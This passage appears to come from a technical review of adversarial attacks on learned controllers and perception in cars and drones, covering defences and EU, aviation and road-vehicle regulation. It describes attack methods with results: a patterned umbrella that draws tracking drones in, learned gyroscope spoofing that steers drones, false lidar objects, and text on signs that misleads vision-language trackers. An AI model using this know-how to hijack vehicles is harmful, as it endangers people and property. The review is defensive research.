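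with J_r for expected reward, J_c for expected safety cost and κ for the permitted cost, as before. No program can try every attack, so they train against one strong attack, either the one that seeks the highest cost or the one that seeks the highest reward. In each round the controller drives on false observations, a safe learning algorithm updates it from those runs, and the attacker adapts to the new controller. The budget starts small and grows, because a strong attacker at the outset would keep the controller from exploring its task.

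A controller that stays within its limit under the worst possible attack also stays within it under any weaker one. But the attacker used in training chooses attacks using learned estimates of future cost or reward and can miss the worst one, so this guarantee doesn't apply to the trained controller.

Smoothness regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective when a false observation ỹ changes the controller's choice of command:

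penalty = D_KL(π(·|ỹ) ‖ π(·|y))

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. For a controller that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its command, the penalty equals (change in command)²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1, a false reading of 0.05 gives the original car controller a penalty of 0.5 and the gentler one a penalty of 0.125, so training favours gentle controllers. The usual version calculates the penalty for the false observation that changes the command most, but Liu and colleagues also tried the observations that their two attacks produce.

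The table compares four ways of training. Each entry gives the average safety cost under the more damaging of the two attacks, followed in brackets by the reward without an attack. Liu and colleagues used the same attack budgets in training and testing, 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others, and set the safety cost limit at 5.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training with random errors | Regulariser with highest-cost observations | Adversarial training with highest-reward attack |
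|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.1 (561) | 183.9 (557) | 3.3 (552) | 0.0 (498) |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 (346) | 33.3 (343) | 23.0 (223) | 6.6 (226) |
| Ant-Run | 120.7 (703) | 81.0 (698) | 38.5 (383) | 1.6 (596) |
| Car-Circle | 89.2 (447) | 95.2 (430) | 91.1 (439) | 2.2 (275) |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 (707) | 23.3 (729) | 54.7 (480) | 6.8 (358) |
| Ant-Circle | 80.6 (187) | 54.5 (140) | 0.0 (0.7) | 5.7 (123) |

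Adversarial training kept the cost within the limit in three tasks and close to it in the others, but reduced the reward by 11 to 49 per cent. The regulariser worked well only in Car-Run. Its perfect score in Ant-Circle came from robots that earned almost no reward and so had not learned the task. Training with random errors did not protect the car.

Liu and colleagues warn that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because it needs an attack at every step of data collection, and that it may be unstable in more complex tasks.

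### A second test with the opposite ranking

Fan and colleagues attacked one copy of each of these hardened controllers with the surrogate attack they built from recordings of safe driving. They rebuilt the attacker's models for each controller and used a budget of 0.10. The table shows the average safety cost over 50 runs.

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
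| Adversarial, highest-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, highest-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regulariser, largest change of command | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regulariser, highest-cost observations | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regulariser, highest-reward observations | 31.3 | 13.8 | – |

(The dash marks a controller that earned almost no reward even without an attack.)

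The regularisers were the most effective defence here. The best one cut the cost in Car-Circle from 96.8 to 0.8, while adversarial training and training with random errors left it between 65 and 72. When tested with random errors of the same size, the three controllers trained by those two methods had costs of only 0.1 to 15 in Car-Circle, against 48 for the ordinary controller. An engineer who tested them only with random errors would have wrongly concluded that the problem was largely solved.

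The difference in attack budgets explains part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained the car with errors of up to 0.05 and the drone with errors of up to 0.025, while Fan and colleagues' attacker could introduce errors two to four times as large. A car that aims for 1.44 metres per second can tolerate a speed reading that is 0.05 too low, but a reading that is 0.10 too low takes it to 1.54. Adversarial training prepares a controller for errors up to a chosen size, so the designer has to guess how large an attacker's errors will be.

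In Drone-Run, adversarial training and training with random errors seem to have increased the cost under the surrogate attack, from 65.6 for the ordinary controller to between 108 and 259. This is weak evidence of harm, because the surrogate attack happened to work badly on the ordinary controller, which was probably no safer than the trained ones. Random errors of the same size gave it a cost of 128.8, and an attack through its own network gave it 267.1, more than any figure in the table.

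The regulariser's success is harder to reconcile with the first test, in which Liu and colleagues found that the same kind of regulariser left a cost of 91.1 in Car-Circle at half the budget. Fan and colleagues tested a single trained copy, while Liu and colleagues averaged over five. The attacks also differ, and an attack guided by the controller's own predicted costs may find errors that one guided by a score learned from recordings misses. Safety decisions should be based on the higher figure, since a real attacker would choose whichever attack works.

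The defence again lowered the reward earned without an attack, from 1,137 to 553 in Drone-Run. The task rewards progress and penalises speeding, so a drone that makes half the progress probably also flies well below the speed limit. Some of its safety may therefore come from low speed rather than from smoothness.

### Slower driving and spoiled recordings

Fan and colleagues found more direct evidence that cautious controllers are safer under attack. Car-Run controllers trained with the FOCOPS algorithm drove more slowly than the ordinary controller and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward. They had no violations at attack budgets of up to 0.10, even when the attacker could use their gradients. At 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller.

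This defence takes little effort compared with the others, and an engineer can apply it by lowering the speed limit used in training, without knowing about neural networks. But the zero depends on which attack is used. Liu and colleagues' highest-cost attack caused an average cost of 27 against their own FOCOPS controllers in Car-Run, at a budget of only 0.05.

The owner of the recordings can also try to make them useless to an attacker. Fan and colleagues added noise to the recorded observations or commands, or mixed in runs of random driving, and then built the attack from the altered data. In Drone-Circle the cost fell in 14 of 15 conditions, to between 15 and 70 per cent of its former level. However, when a legitimate user trained a controller by imitating the same recordings, its reward also fell, from 740 to at most 387. In Drone-Run the altered recordings made the attack 2.4 to 25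 times as damaging at budgets of up to 0.10. This defence is hard to recommend because a defender can't predict whether it will weaken or strengthen the attack.

### Constraints for ordinary driving

Adversarial training can worsen driving when there is no attack, because the controller may respond to a correct reading as if it had been falsified. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, add two constraints to prevent this. The task is a left turn across traffic. The adversary, much like the one in Fan, Lei and colleagues' sparse attack, is rewarded only for collisions and chooses which acceleration to provoke from the controller.

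The car maximises its own reward subject to

average of Q_adv(y, π(y)) ≤ 0.01

average of (π(y) − π(ỹ))² ≤ 0.01

Q_adv is the adversary's estimate of the future collisions a command will cause. The first constraint thus makes the car choose commands for which its own adversary predicts few collisions when the readings y are correct. The second is a form of smoothness regularisation, with a fixed limit instead of a penalty of fixed weight. Training raises the weight of each constraint while the car violates it and lowers the weight once the car satisfies it.

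The table gives the share of turns that the car completed without a collision. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DARRL is an earlier form of adversarial training whose attacker looks only one step ahead.

| Budget | SAC | SAC with a safety limit | DARRL | With both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
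| 0.03 | 35.4% | 16.8% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The method helps against the larger errors but not at 0.01, where ordinary SAC did better. It is slightly slower without an attack, averaging 12.57 metres per second compared with 13.12 for the fastest method. At a budget of 0.05, about one turn in eight still ended in a collision, which is too many for use on public roads.

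The car's higher success rate at 0.05 than at 0.03 is odd, because an attacker with the larger budget can also use the smaller errors. If the same controller produced both results, a stronger attack was available at 0.05 and 87.2 per cent overstates the car's resistance. If each budget had its own controller, the two figures are not comparable.

Fan, Wei and colleagues also measured how much small errors along the gradient changed each controller's command. Among the controllers they compared with their own, one trained with the TD3 algorithm changed its command least, but it completed only 5.3 per cent of turns under the attack at 0.05. An attacker can add up small changes until the car is in the wrong place, so smoothness around single observations is not enough.

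### Training with knowledge of the attack

A controller trained against one kind of attack may fail against another. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving a simulated drone more information in training than it would have in flight. A teacher network receives the sensor readings along with details of the attack, namely which sensor it affects, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The teacher condenses this information into 20 features, and the controller learns to fly from these features by reinforcement learning.

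A second network, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's features from the last 200 time steps of ordinary measurements, with a further penalty if its features lead to different commands. In flight the student replaces the teacher, and the controller stays the same. The history helps because a false reading often contradicts it. If the satellite position drifts by five metres while the accelerometer registers no movement, the drone has probably stayed where it was.

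Against attacks of the kinds seen in training, ARMOR completed 83 to 94 per cent of missions, depending on the sensor, and never crashed. Ordinary adversarial training did almost as well, with 78 to 92 per cent and no crashes. The difference appeared when Dash and colleagues trained on one sensor and attacked others:

| Sensor attacked in training | Sensors attacked in the test | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes | Adversarial training: success | Adversarial training: crashes |
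|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Gyroscope | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Satellite position | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Gyroscope | Satellite position | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Gyroscope | Satellite position and accelerometer | 55% | 8% | 5% | 80% |

This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training can leave a controller prepared for only one attack. ARMOR also needed only about 600,000 training steps instead of 1.2 million, and it flew as well as an undefended controller when neither was under attack.

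A mission counts as successful if the drone ends within 5 metres of its goal, so the success rates need careful interpretation. Under satellite errors that grew slowly, ARMOR completed 81 per cent of missions but was 3.2 metres off on average, enough to cause a collision in a narrow passage. The attacks on new sensors were "unseen" only in a limited sense, because the same program generated them from preset patterns such as drifts and oscillations, and none was designed to mislead the student network. That network takes in 12 quantities at each of 200 time steps, so an attacker who knows its weights could manipulate up to 2,400 inputs, although someone spoofing a single sensor from outside could alter only some of them.

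### Shields that take over

An engineer who can't retrain a controller can add a second one as a shield. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, built shields for 20 controllers of simulated walking robots, vehicles and aircraft, including a model of an F-16. They searched around ordinary runs for states from which the controller would later fail. They then trained a detector to recognise these states and an auxiliary controller to escape from them, rewarding the auxiliary controller for each step that the detector rated safe. In operation, the detector selects which controller acts at each step.

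The shield prevented between 82.6 and 100 per cent of the failures that the search had found. Some failures remained, partly because recovery is impossible from some states, such as when a robot is already falling forwards. The shield changed the reward by only 5.78 per cent on average.

The attack in this study physically moves the machine, much as a bump or gust would, and the shield receives the true state. The results therefore apply to physical disturbances, not to falsified measurements.

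A predictive safety filter replaces the learned detector with a plan. As Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, describe it, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise |u₀ − u_learned|, where u₀ is the first command of a plan that

- starts at the measured state and follows the model of the machine,
- stays within the motors' limits and the safety limits at every step, and
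- ends in a region where the machine can remain safe indefinitely.

A car that drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a wall and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.125 metres to stop. If the wall is 1.3 metres away, the filter lets the car keep its speed for another tenth of a second, because 1.15 metres will remain. After that the filter has to brake, whatever the learned controller proposes.

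If a shove then moves the car to within a metre of the wall, no plan satisfies the conditions and the basic filter cannot return a command. To handle this, Wabersich and Zeilinger compute the smallest violation that any plan could achieve. Among the plans that achieve it, they choose the one whose command is closest to the learned one. They prove that the violation measure shrinks until normal plans become possible again, provided the model is correct and nothing else disturbs the machine. Their numerical examples include a vehicle, but none of them involves an attacker.

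### A filter that reads the same false measurement

The plan starts at the measured state, so an observation attack can mislead it, much as a false forecast misled a predictive controller. If the attacker instead adds 0.10 m to the line-following robot's measured position, the robot is again 0.079 m to the right of its line after seven steps, just short of the wall at 0.08 m. Its measured position is 0.021 m to the left of the line, so the controller commands a speed of 0.042 m/s to the right. A filter that uses the same reading predicts that the robot will be 0.017 m to the left after the next step, almost 0.10 m from the wall, so it allows the command and the robot hits the wall.

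The model and the filter's calculation are both correct, and checking the command more often or planning further ahead wouldn't help. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a 2026 paper on learned control of radio networks, attributes this more generally to an attacker's ability to make two different runs produce identical measurements. The paper contrasts this with random sensor errors, because an engineer can measure how often those occur and use the rate to bound the risk, whereas an attacker has no such error rate.

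The weakness can cause failures without an attacker. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with a standard safety filter collided with an obstacle because its estimate of its position had drifted. The paper's remedy is a learned safety margin that allows for such errors.

If the designer knows that the error in the position reading can't exceed 0.10 m, the filter can protect the line-following robot by considering every position that fits the reading. After seven steps, these positions range from 0.079 m to the right of the line to 0.121 m to the left. The only commands that are safe at all of these positions move the robot right at no more than 0.01 m/s, so the filter overrides the controller and the robot stops short of the wall.

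The filter cannot distinguish correct readings from false ones, so it applies the same margin when there is no attack. It keeps the reading at least 0.02 m to the left of the line, so the robot runs 0.02 m off its path. If there were a second wall 0.08 m to the left of the line, the corridor would be 0.16 m wide, narrower than the 0.20 m uncertainty in the robot's position, and no filter could guarantee safety.

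### Filters that allow for false measurements

When a neural network estimates position from camera images, a small change in the pixels can cause a position error of unknown size. At every step, Rober and colleagues use a verification program to compute the range of positions the network could report for any image within the attack budget, then widen this range by the network's known error on clean images. The filter accepts the proposed command only if it is safe for every state in the range. Otherwise, it issues the command that is best for the worst of these states.

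With this filter, the simulated taxiing aircraft stayed on its runway under the same attack that had sent it off. So did 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the falsified images. At one point the range of possible positions extended beyond the edge of the runway, and the filter steered right as sharply as permitted. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute, within the aircraft's 0.1-second control interval.

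In the simulation of the circling vehicle and its four landmarks, a standard filter given the falsified measurements let the vehicle leave the safe area, while the new filter kept it inside in every run shown. The attack caused larger errors when most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, because the distances then gave little information about movement across that diagonal. Moving a landmark is a simple protection that needs no software change.

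The guarantee requires a correct budget and a range of states that isn't too large for the safe region. The theory covers one command at a time. The filter is calculated on a grid over the state space, so computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The runway images were 8 by 16 pixels.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, assume that the attacker can falsify up to a given number of sensors by any amount, while the rest have only ordinary noise. This covers an attacker who takes over one sensor completely, which a budget on every pixel does not. For each combination of sensors that might be uncorrupted, their filter checks which states could have produced those sensors' recent readings. It then permits only commands that are safe for every state found this way.

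If a robot has two position sensors, one of which may be false, and they show 0.00 m and 0.10 m, both positions are possible and the filter has to keep the robot safe at both. A third sensor that agrees with the first rules out the second reading. Redundancy therefore helps this filter more than it helps a learned controller that mixes all its inputs. But the number of possible combinations of false outputs grows quickly. If 5 of 20 sensor outputs may be false, there are 15,504 combinations.

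Tan and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real drone that had to stay inside a permitted zone. Under a sensor attack, the drone behaved unsafely without the filter and safely with it. Their proof assumes that a suitable command always exists, which is hard to check in advance. When the filter found none, they commanded the drone to stay still. This is sensible in an empty zone, but a drone with a falsified speed reading could drift instead of staying still.

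### Compensating for false commands

Filters act before the command leaves the controller, so they can't stop an attacker who changes it afterwards. *Resilient Control Lyapunov Function-based Quadratic Program for Quadrotors Under Cyberattacks* (Wang, Tasneem and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that corrects an error more strongly the longer it lasts. This controller is not learned, but it makes the smallest necessary change to a proposed command, so an engineer could in principle place it after a learned one.

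Let s be a weighted sum of the tracking error and its rate of change. The controller adds a push of about e^ρ against the error, and ρ grows in proportion to the size of s:

rate of change of ρ = θ·|s|

with θ a constant that the designer sets. The error starts to shrink once e^ρ exceeds the false signal. A false signal of 5 requires ρ to reach about 1.6, and one ten times as large requires only 3.9, so the controller can keep up even with an attack that grows without limit.

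One test compared a resilient controller with the original on a simulated quadrotor that had already lost two of its four rotors. Ten seconds into the flight, an attack began adding false signals that grew steadily. The original controller lost control of the drone, but the resilient one kept it in a stable hover, at a height of about 0.2 metres instead of the planned zero.

The proof assumes that the motors can supply any force the controller commands. Real motors have limits, so an attack that keeps growing will eventually exceed what they can counteract. Noise and wind also increase ρ, which never falls, so a long flight could leave the controller reacting too sharply even without an attack. The design also assumes accurate measurements of the drone's state. If the position were falsified, the growing force would drive the drone towards the wrong place.

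### Attacking the defence again

Shi and colleagues' robot, which fell to pushes from the other side after retraining, showed why a defence has to face a new attacker and not just a replay of the old attack. Xiong and colleagues' results show how much the two tests can differ. They first replayed the kind of attack that had worked on each original controller, with the shield switched on. Then they repeated the whole search on the controller and its shield together:

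| Simulated machine and training algorithm | Old attacks stopped by the shield | Reduction in unsafe states found by a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Hopper, PPO | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Ant, SAC | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| F-16, PPO | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Helicopter, DDPG | 100% | 100% |

The humanoid's shield performs very well in the first test. In the second, the search still found about three quarters as many unsafe states as before, because the shield had learned to recognise the old ones. For the F-16, the two tests agree. An engineer could not have told from the first column alone which of these machines was still vulnerable.

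An attack can also fail because the attacker searched badly. Against the best regularised controller in Car-Circle, Fan and colleagues' surrogate attack caused a cost of 0.8, but an attack using the controller's own gradients raised it to 7.5. For three of the nine adversarially trained controllers, an attack built from recordings of an undefended controller was stronger at every budget than one built from recordings of the target itself. A fair test therefore includes several attackers, at least one with full access to the controller and the defence.

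Liu and colleagues partly meet this standard because they computed their attacks from each finished controller and its own cost and reward estimates. Fan, Wei and colleagues used the same design of adversary in training and in the main test, which may favour their method, but they also ran simpler gradient and noise tests. Dash and colleagues used preset signals, and Wang and colleagues used only one preset signal, so neither study shows what an attacker who knew the defence could do. The proof for Rober and colleagues' filter covers untested attacks, but only within the assumed budget.

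An attacker who knows how a filter reacts can also exploit that reaction. If a drone stops in the air when its sensor readings conflict, falsifying one sensor is enough to interrupt a delivery or hold the drone in the path of another aircraft. A test that counts only departures from the permitted zone would record that flight as a success for the defence.

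## Deployed systems: reported incidents, ways in, and what regulators require

A limited search of public reports found no confirmed case of someone deliberately attacking a learned tracking controller in ordinary service. A more thorough search might find one, but researchers carried out all the attacks this search found.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes an article on an academic study of altered road signs. An entry in the database therefore doesn't prove that anyone carried out an attack outside a study.

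The closest case to an attack on a deployed system involved a production car. In 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* described an attack on lane recognition that didn't require taking over the car's software first. Stickers on the road could lead the car into oncoming traffic, as Schneier recounts in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. The researchers also gained remote control of the steering, but this required deep access to the car's computer.

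### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Investigators may not recognise an attack. A machine's log contains the readings its controller received, so after an observation attack the log may show only sensible responses to plausible readings. Ordinary faults can also look like attacks. Sara Rampazzi, who led a study of distance errors in cameras, points out in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that such errors can also happen naturally.

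Some victims have reasons not to report an attack. A company may fear damage to its reputation, and someone who was using a drone to stalk a person is unlikely to report losing it to that person.

If investigators recognise and publish only one attack in 20 on average, the chance that 20 independent attacks produce no report is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent.

Attackers may also have had few learned controllers to target. Most of the machines in the tests below use a neural network only to interpret camera images or lidar data, and a conventional controller does the steering or braking. An attack on such a machine can be just as dangerous, but it isn't strictly an attack on a learned controller. The absence of reports could mean that attacks are difficult, that nobody has had a reason to try, or that nobody noticed. Tests on real machines can at least show whether the machines act on false inputs.

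### An umbrella that draws in a drone

Some consumer drones follow and film a person. A neural network draws a box around the person in each image, and a controller moves the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the network draws a box half as tall as the person, the drone halves its distance, for example from 12 metres to 6.

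Xie, Fakih and colleagues, in *FlyTrap* (2026), caused this error with a patterned umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the network draws its box around a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer to make up for the apparent distance. The researchers flew three commercial drones ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
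|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Nine metres is within range of a net gun, and the researchers did catch the DJI Mini 4 Pro with one. They count a distance of half a metre as a crash, partly because the person can then hit the drone with the umbrella, so a "crash" in their results doesn't always mean that the drone flew into someone unaided. With only ten flights per drone, a result of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate from 26 to 88 per cent.

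Xie and colleagues had no access to the software of these drones. Only the umbrella with a pattern resembling a standing person worked on them. The researchers suspect that the two lighter drones lack the DJI Mini 4 Pro's check on the tracking result.

They also report 100 per cent success on a drone whose network they knew. But in that test, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box regained its original size. The result is good evidence that the network was wrong at every distance, but weaker evidence of how the drone would have behaved in flight.

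The umbrella causes perception errors but does not alter the controller. A better controller could still limit the damage, for instance by using a separate sensor to keep a minimum distance.

### Patches carried by a second drone

In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues mounted printed patterns on one drone to mislead another. The victim was a small Crazyflie drone that used a neural network to estimate a person's position so that it could follow them. The attackers knew the network's weights and wanted the victim to fly along a smooth curve that swung half a metre to either side.

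The paper gives no success rate, only the victim's average distance from the curve:

| Present during the flight | Average distance from the attacker's curve |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

Hanfeld and colleagues' conclusion that they can force the victim onto a chosen path is stronger than their flights support. If the curve was roughly a sine wave, a drone hovering at its centre would have been 0.32 m away on average. The lowest error was also partly luck, because the person distracted the victim in the second half of that flight and happened to move in a way that reduced the error.

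The patch did divert the victim's tracking away from the person, so the network was vulnerable. Steering was harder because drag from the patch kept the attacking drone from flying fast. Tests on recorded images don't include this drag, which is one reason to distrust claims of full control based on images alone.

### Steering a drone through its gyroscope

A drone's gyroscope measures how fast the drone is rotating. Two widely used autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, use this reading almost immediately to keep the drone level, but they correct errors in it much more slowly. No other sensor measures rotation directly, so the autopilot has to infer the error from a growing mismatch between its estimated position and the position from satellite navigation.

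Han and Kim, in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, compared a constant gyroscope error with an error in the accelerometer, which measures changes of speed. They sized the errors to have about the same effect in the first second. In 50 simulated flights with each error, the autopilot began correcting the accelerometer error after an average of 0.14 seconds, and the drone strayed 2.2 metres at most. With the gyroscope error, the autopilot took an average of 2.46 seconds to begin correcting, and the drone strayed by an average maximum of 404.5 metres.

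A constant error sends the drone away but doesn't bring it to a chosen place. Han and Kim therefore trained a network to vary the error according to the drone's movements. In 85.1 per cent of 1,200 simulated runs, it steered the drone from 220 metres away into a circle with a 10-metre radius. Their best simple attack succeeded in 20.8 per cent of 24 runs. Without retraining, the network had success rates between 54.2 and 87.5 per cent on nine types of aircraft running ArduPilot.

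They then steered two real quadcopters into a target circle from about 52 metres away. All seven flights succeeded, in gusts of up to 7.9 metres per second. These results suggest a true success rate of at least 65 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

These flights don't show that an outsider could do the same. The false readings entered the autopilot as software messages over a radio link, and the attacking network received data from the drone's own sensors rather than from tracking on the ground. Han and Kim cite earlier work in which a device attached to a drone produced a larger gyroscope error in flight than their attack needs. None of the work they describe combines such a device with outside tracking to steer a drone this way.

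False gyroscope readings, unlike the umbrella, reach the controller before the autopilot's main estimate of position and tilt can correct them. The study tested a learned attacker against a conventional autopilot. A learned controller that uses the same uncorrected readings might be just as vulnerable, but the study doesn't test one.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one, and the distance is

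Z = fB/s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and s is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12 m, a shift of 20 pixels means that the object is 6 metres away.

If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels, which puts the object at 4 metres, matches the two images no better than a shift of 10, which puts it at 12. The software has to choose between them.

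Researchers at the University of Florida and two universities in Japan found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The University of Florida's announcement includes no ranges or success rates, so the result shows that the error can occur on real equipment but not how often.

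The pattern also matters. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated pattern on a small patch had almost no effect, and the software estimated a distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Rampazzi's team says a small pattern can be enough if an attacker places it well. Both findings can be true because the surroundings of a small patch can help the software choose the right match, but it isn't safe to assume that any striped object will fool any camera.

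### False lidar objects, cruise control and emergency braking

Lidar measures distance with laser light. Earlier studies had shown that attackers can make lidar software miss real objects or detect false ones. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested how such errors affect a simulated car's cruise control and emergency braking, neither of which used a learned controller.

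| Error on the highway | Result | With a simple safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A false object appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | 63.7% fewer false stops |
| The car in front disappears for over 0.4 s | Collision in 27.3% of runs | Collision in 9.4% of runs |

When the car in front reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds and caused the collisions. At 108 km/h, a car travels 18 metres in that time. Braking suddenly for a false object on a highway also endangers the traffic behind.

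One safeguard made the car brake only after an object had appeared in three consecutive frames. An attacker who knew this rule could keep the false object visible for longer, but the study didn't test that. The other safeguard slowed the car when detections became unreliable, which lengthened trips by only 6.8 per cent.

Ganiuly and colleagues inserted the errors after the perception stage, so their percentages describe how a car reacts once perception has failed. The chance of a successful attack on a real car is lower, depending on how often the lidar software withstands the attack. The result still matters for learned controllers because replacing one with a simple rule doesn't help if the rule receives the same false objects.

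### From a misread sign to a dangerous movement

UC Irvine (2025) says its researchers ran the first large-scale test of traffic-sign recognition in top-selling car brands. They found that cheap attacks could hide real signs from some vehicles and make others detect signs that didn't exist, which could lead to speeding or needless emergency braking.

Other researchers wrote commands on signs to mislead models that process images and text together. The Decoder reports a success rate of 95.5 per cent against CloudTrack, a system drones use to track objects, and over 87 per cent in physical tests with a robot vehicle. In one case, a drone searching for a police car chose a civilian car with a sign that read "POLICE SANTA CRUZ". According to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink*, the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles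 yet.

A car that misreads a sign may still drive safely, because it may check the sign against a map or earlier images. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* that it is unclear whether attacks on perception models cause harmful driving across different systems and situations. The umbrella attack is stronger evidence of dangerous movement than the sign attacks, because Xie and colleagues measured where the drones went.

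### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail.

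These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of electricity or water. For AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both dates in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

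Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to most of the machines described here. Cars and drones come under separate vehicle and aviation laws, and the Act only obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws, so a manufacturer of a person-following drone can't yet know exactly what it will have to prove.

Article 15 also sets no perturbation budget and no maximum failure rate. A provider could therefore present a controller that withstood one strong attack, even though it might fail under another attack or a larger budget. A proof is more convincing, but providers can usually get one only for small controllers.

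Of the regulators' requirements, detection has the least support from current evidence. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard, a program that checks whether a tracked object moves as it should, on recorded video. It raised an alarm for 60.7 per cent of the original umbrella attacks but only 2.8 per cent of those they had adapted to avoid it. Another detector missed about three quarters of Han and Kim's successful gyroscope attacks. In their PX4 experiments, the autopilot's own gyroscope alarm never went off. Other alarms went off in 20.3 per cent of runs, but the drone then resumed its course towards the attacker's target after an average of 2.1 seconds.

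To address data poisoning, a provider can document where its logs came from and keep protected copies, because a log alone is not proof that nobody altered it.

An organisation that uses a high-risk system (the deployer) must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. These reports should make the public record more informative, but only about serious harm. A drone that ends up in a net without hurting anyone would probably not count as a serious incident.

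### Aviation guidance and the NIST taxonomy

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, but not yet more independent ones. It is also limited to models that finish learning before approval, and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. Many of the controllers in the attack studies therefore fall outside it. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a first step towards turning such guidance into formal rules.

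The guidance asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate, to show that the training data represent them, and to test whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. Applicants must also identify security risks from using machine learning.

Engineers can meet part of this today. The safety proof for the simulated taxiing aircraft, for example, covers a stated set of position errors, so a regulator can examine it. For security, the applicant would also need a proof that covers changes to the camera image, which researchers have so far produced only for very small images.

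NIST's 2025 taxonomy is a voluntary guide that gives engineers common names for attacks and describes the limits of known defences. A deployer can use it to check that a supplier has considered attacks during both training and operation, and attackers with different levels of knowledge. Under the taxonomy, the umbrella is an evasion attack, one that alters a model's input after training.

The taxonomy covers attacks on AI, so it isn't a complete list of the threats to a deployed machine. The system Han and Kim attacked had no learned components, so an engineer who considered only attacks on such components would have missed the weakness in its gyroscope.

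### Road-vehicle standards

Several standards cover safety in cars. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera misjudging the distance to a fence. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which are covered by ISO/SAE 21434 (2021). ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on the safety of AI components.

This division works poorly for striped patterns. The same camera error falls under ISO 21448 if a real fence makes a car brake, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone causes it by projecting the same stripes onto a van, though the same repair would fix both. A manufacturer whose safety and security teams work separately could find the weakness in one process and never test for it in the other.

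ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, and in the EU it has covered all new cars since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to run an audited system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their protections. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor, but it doesn't prescribe a test with calculated patterns or set an acceptable number of failures.

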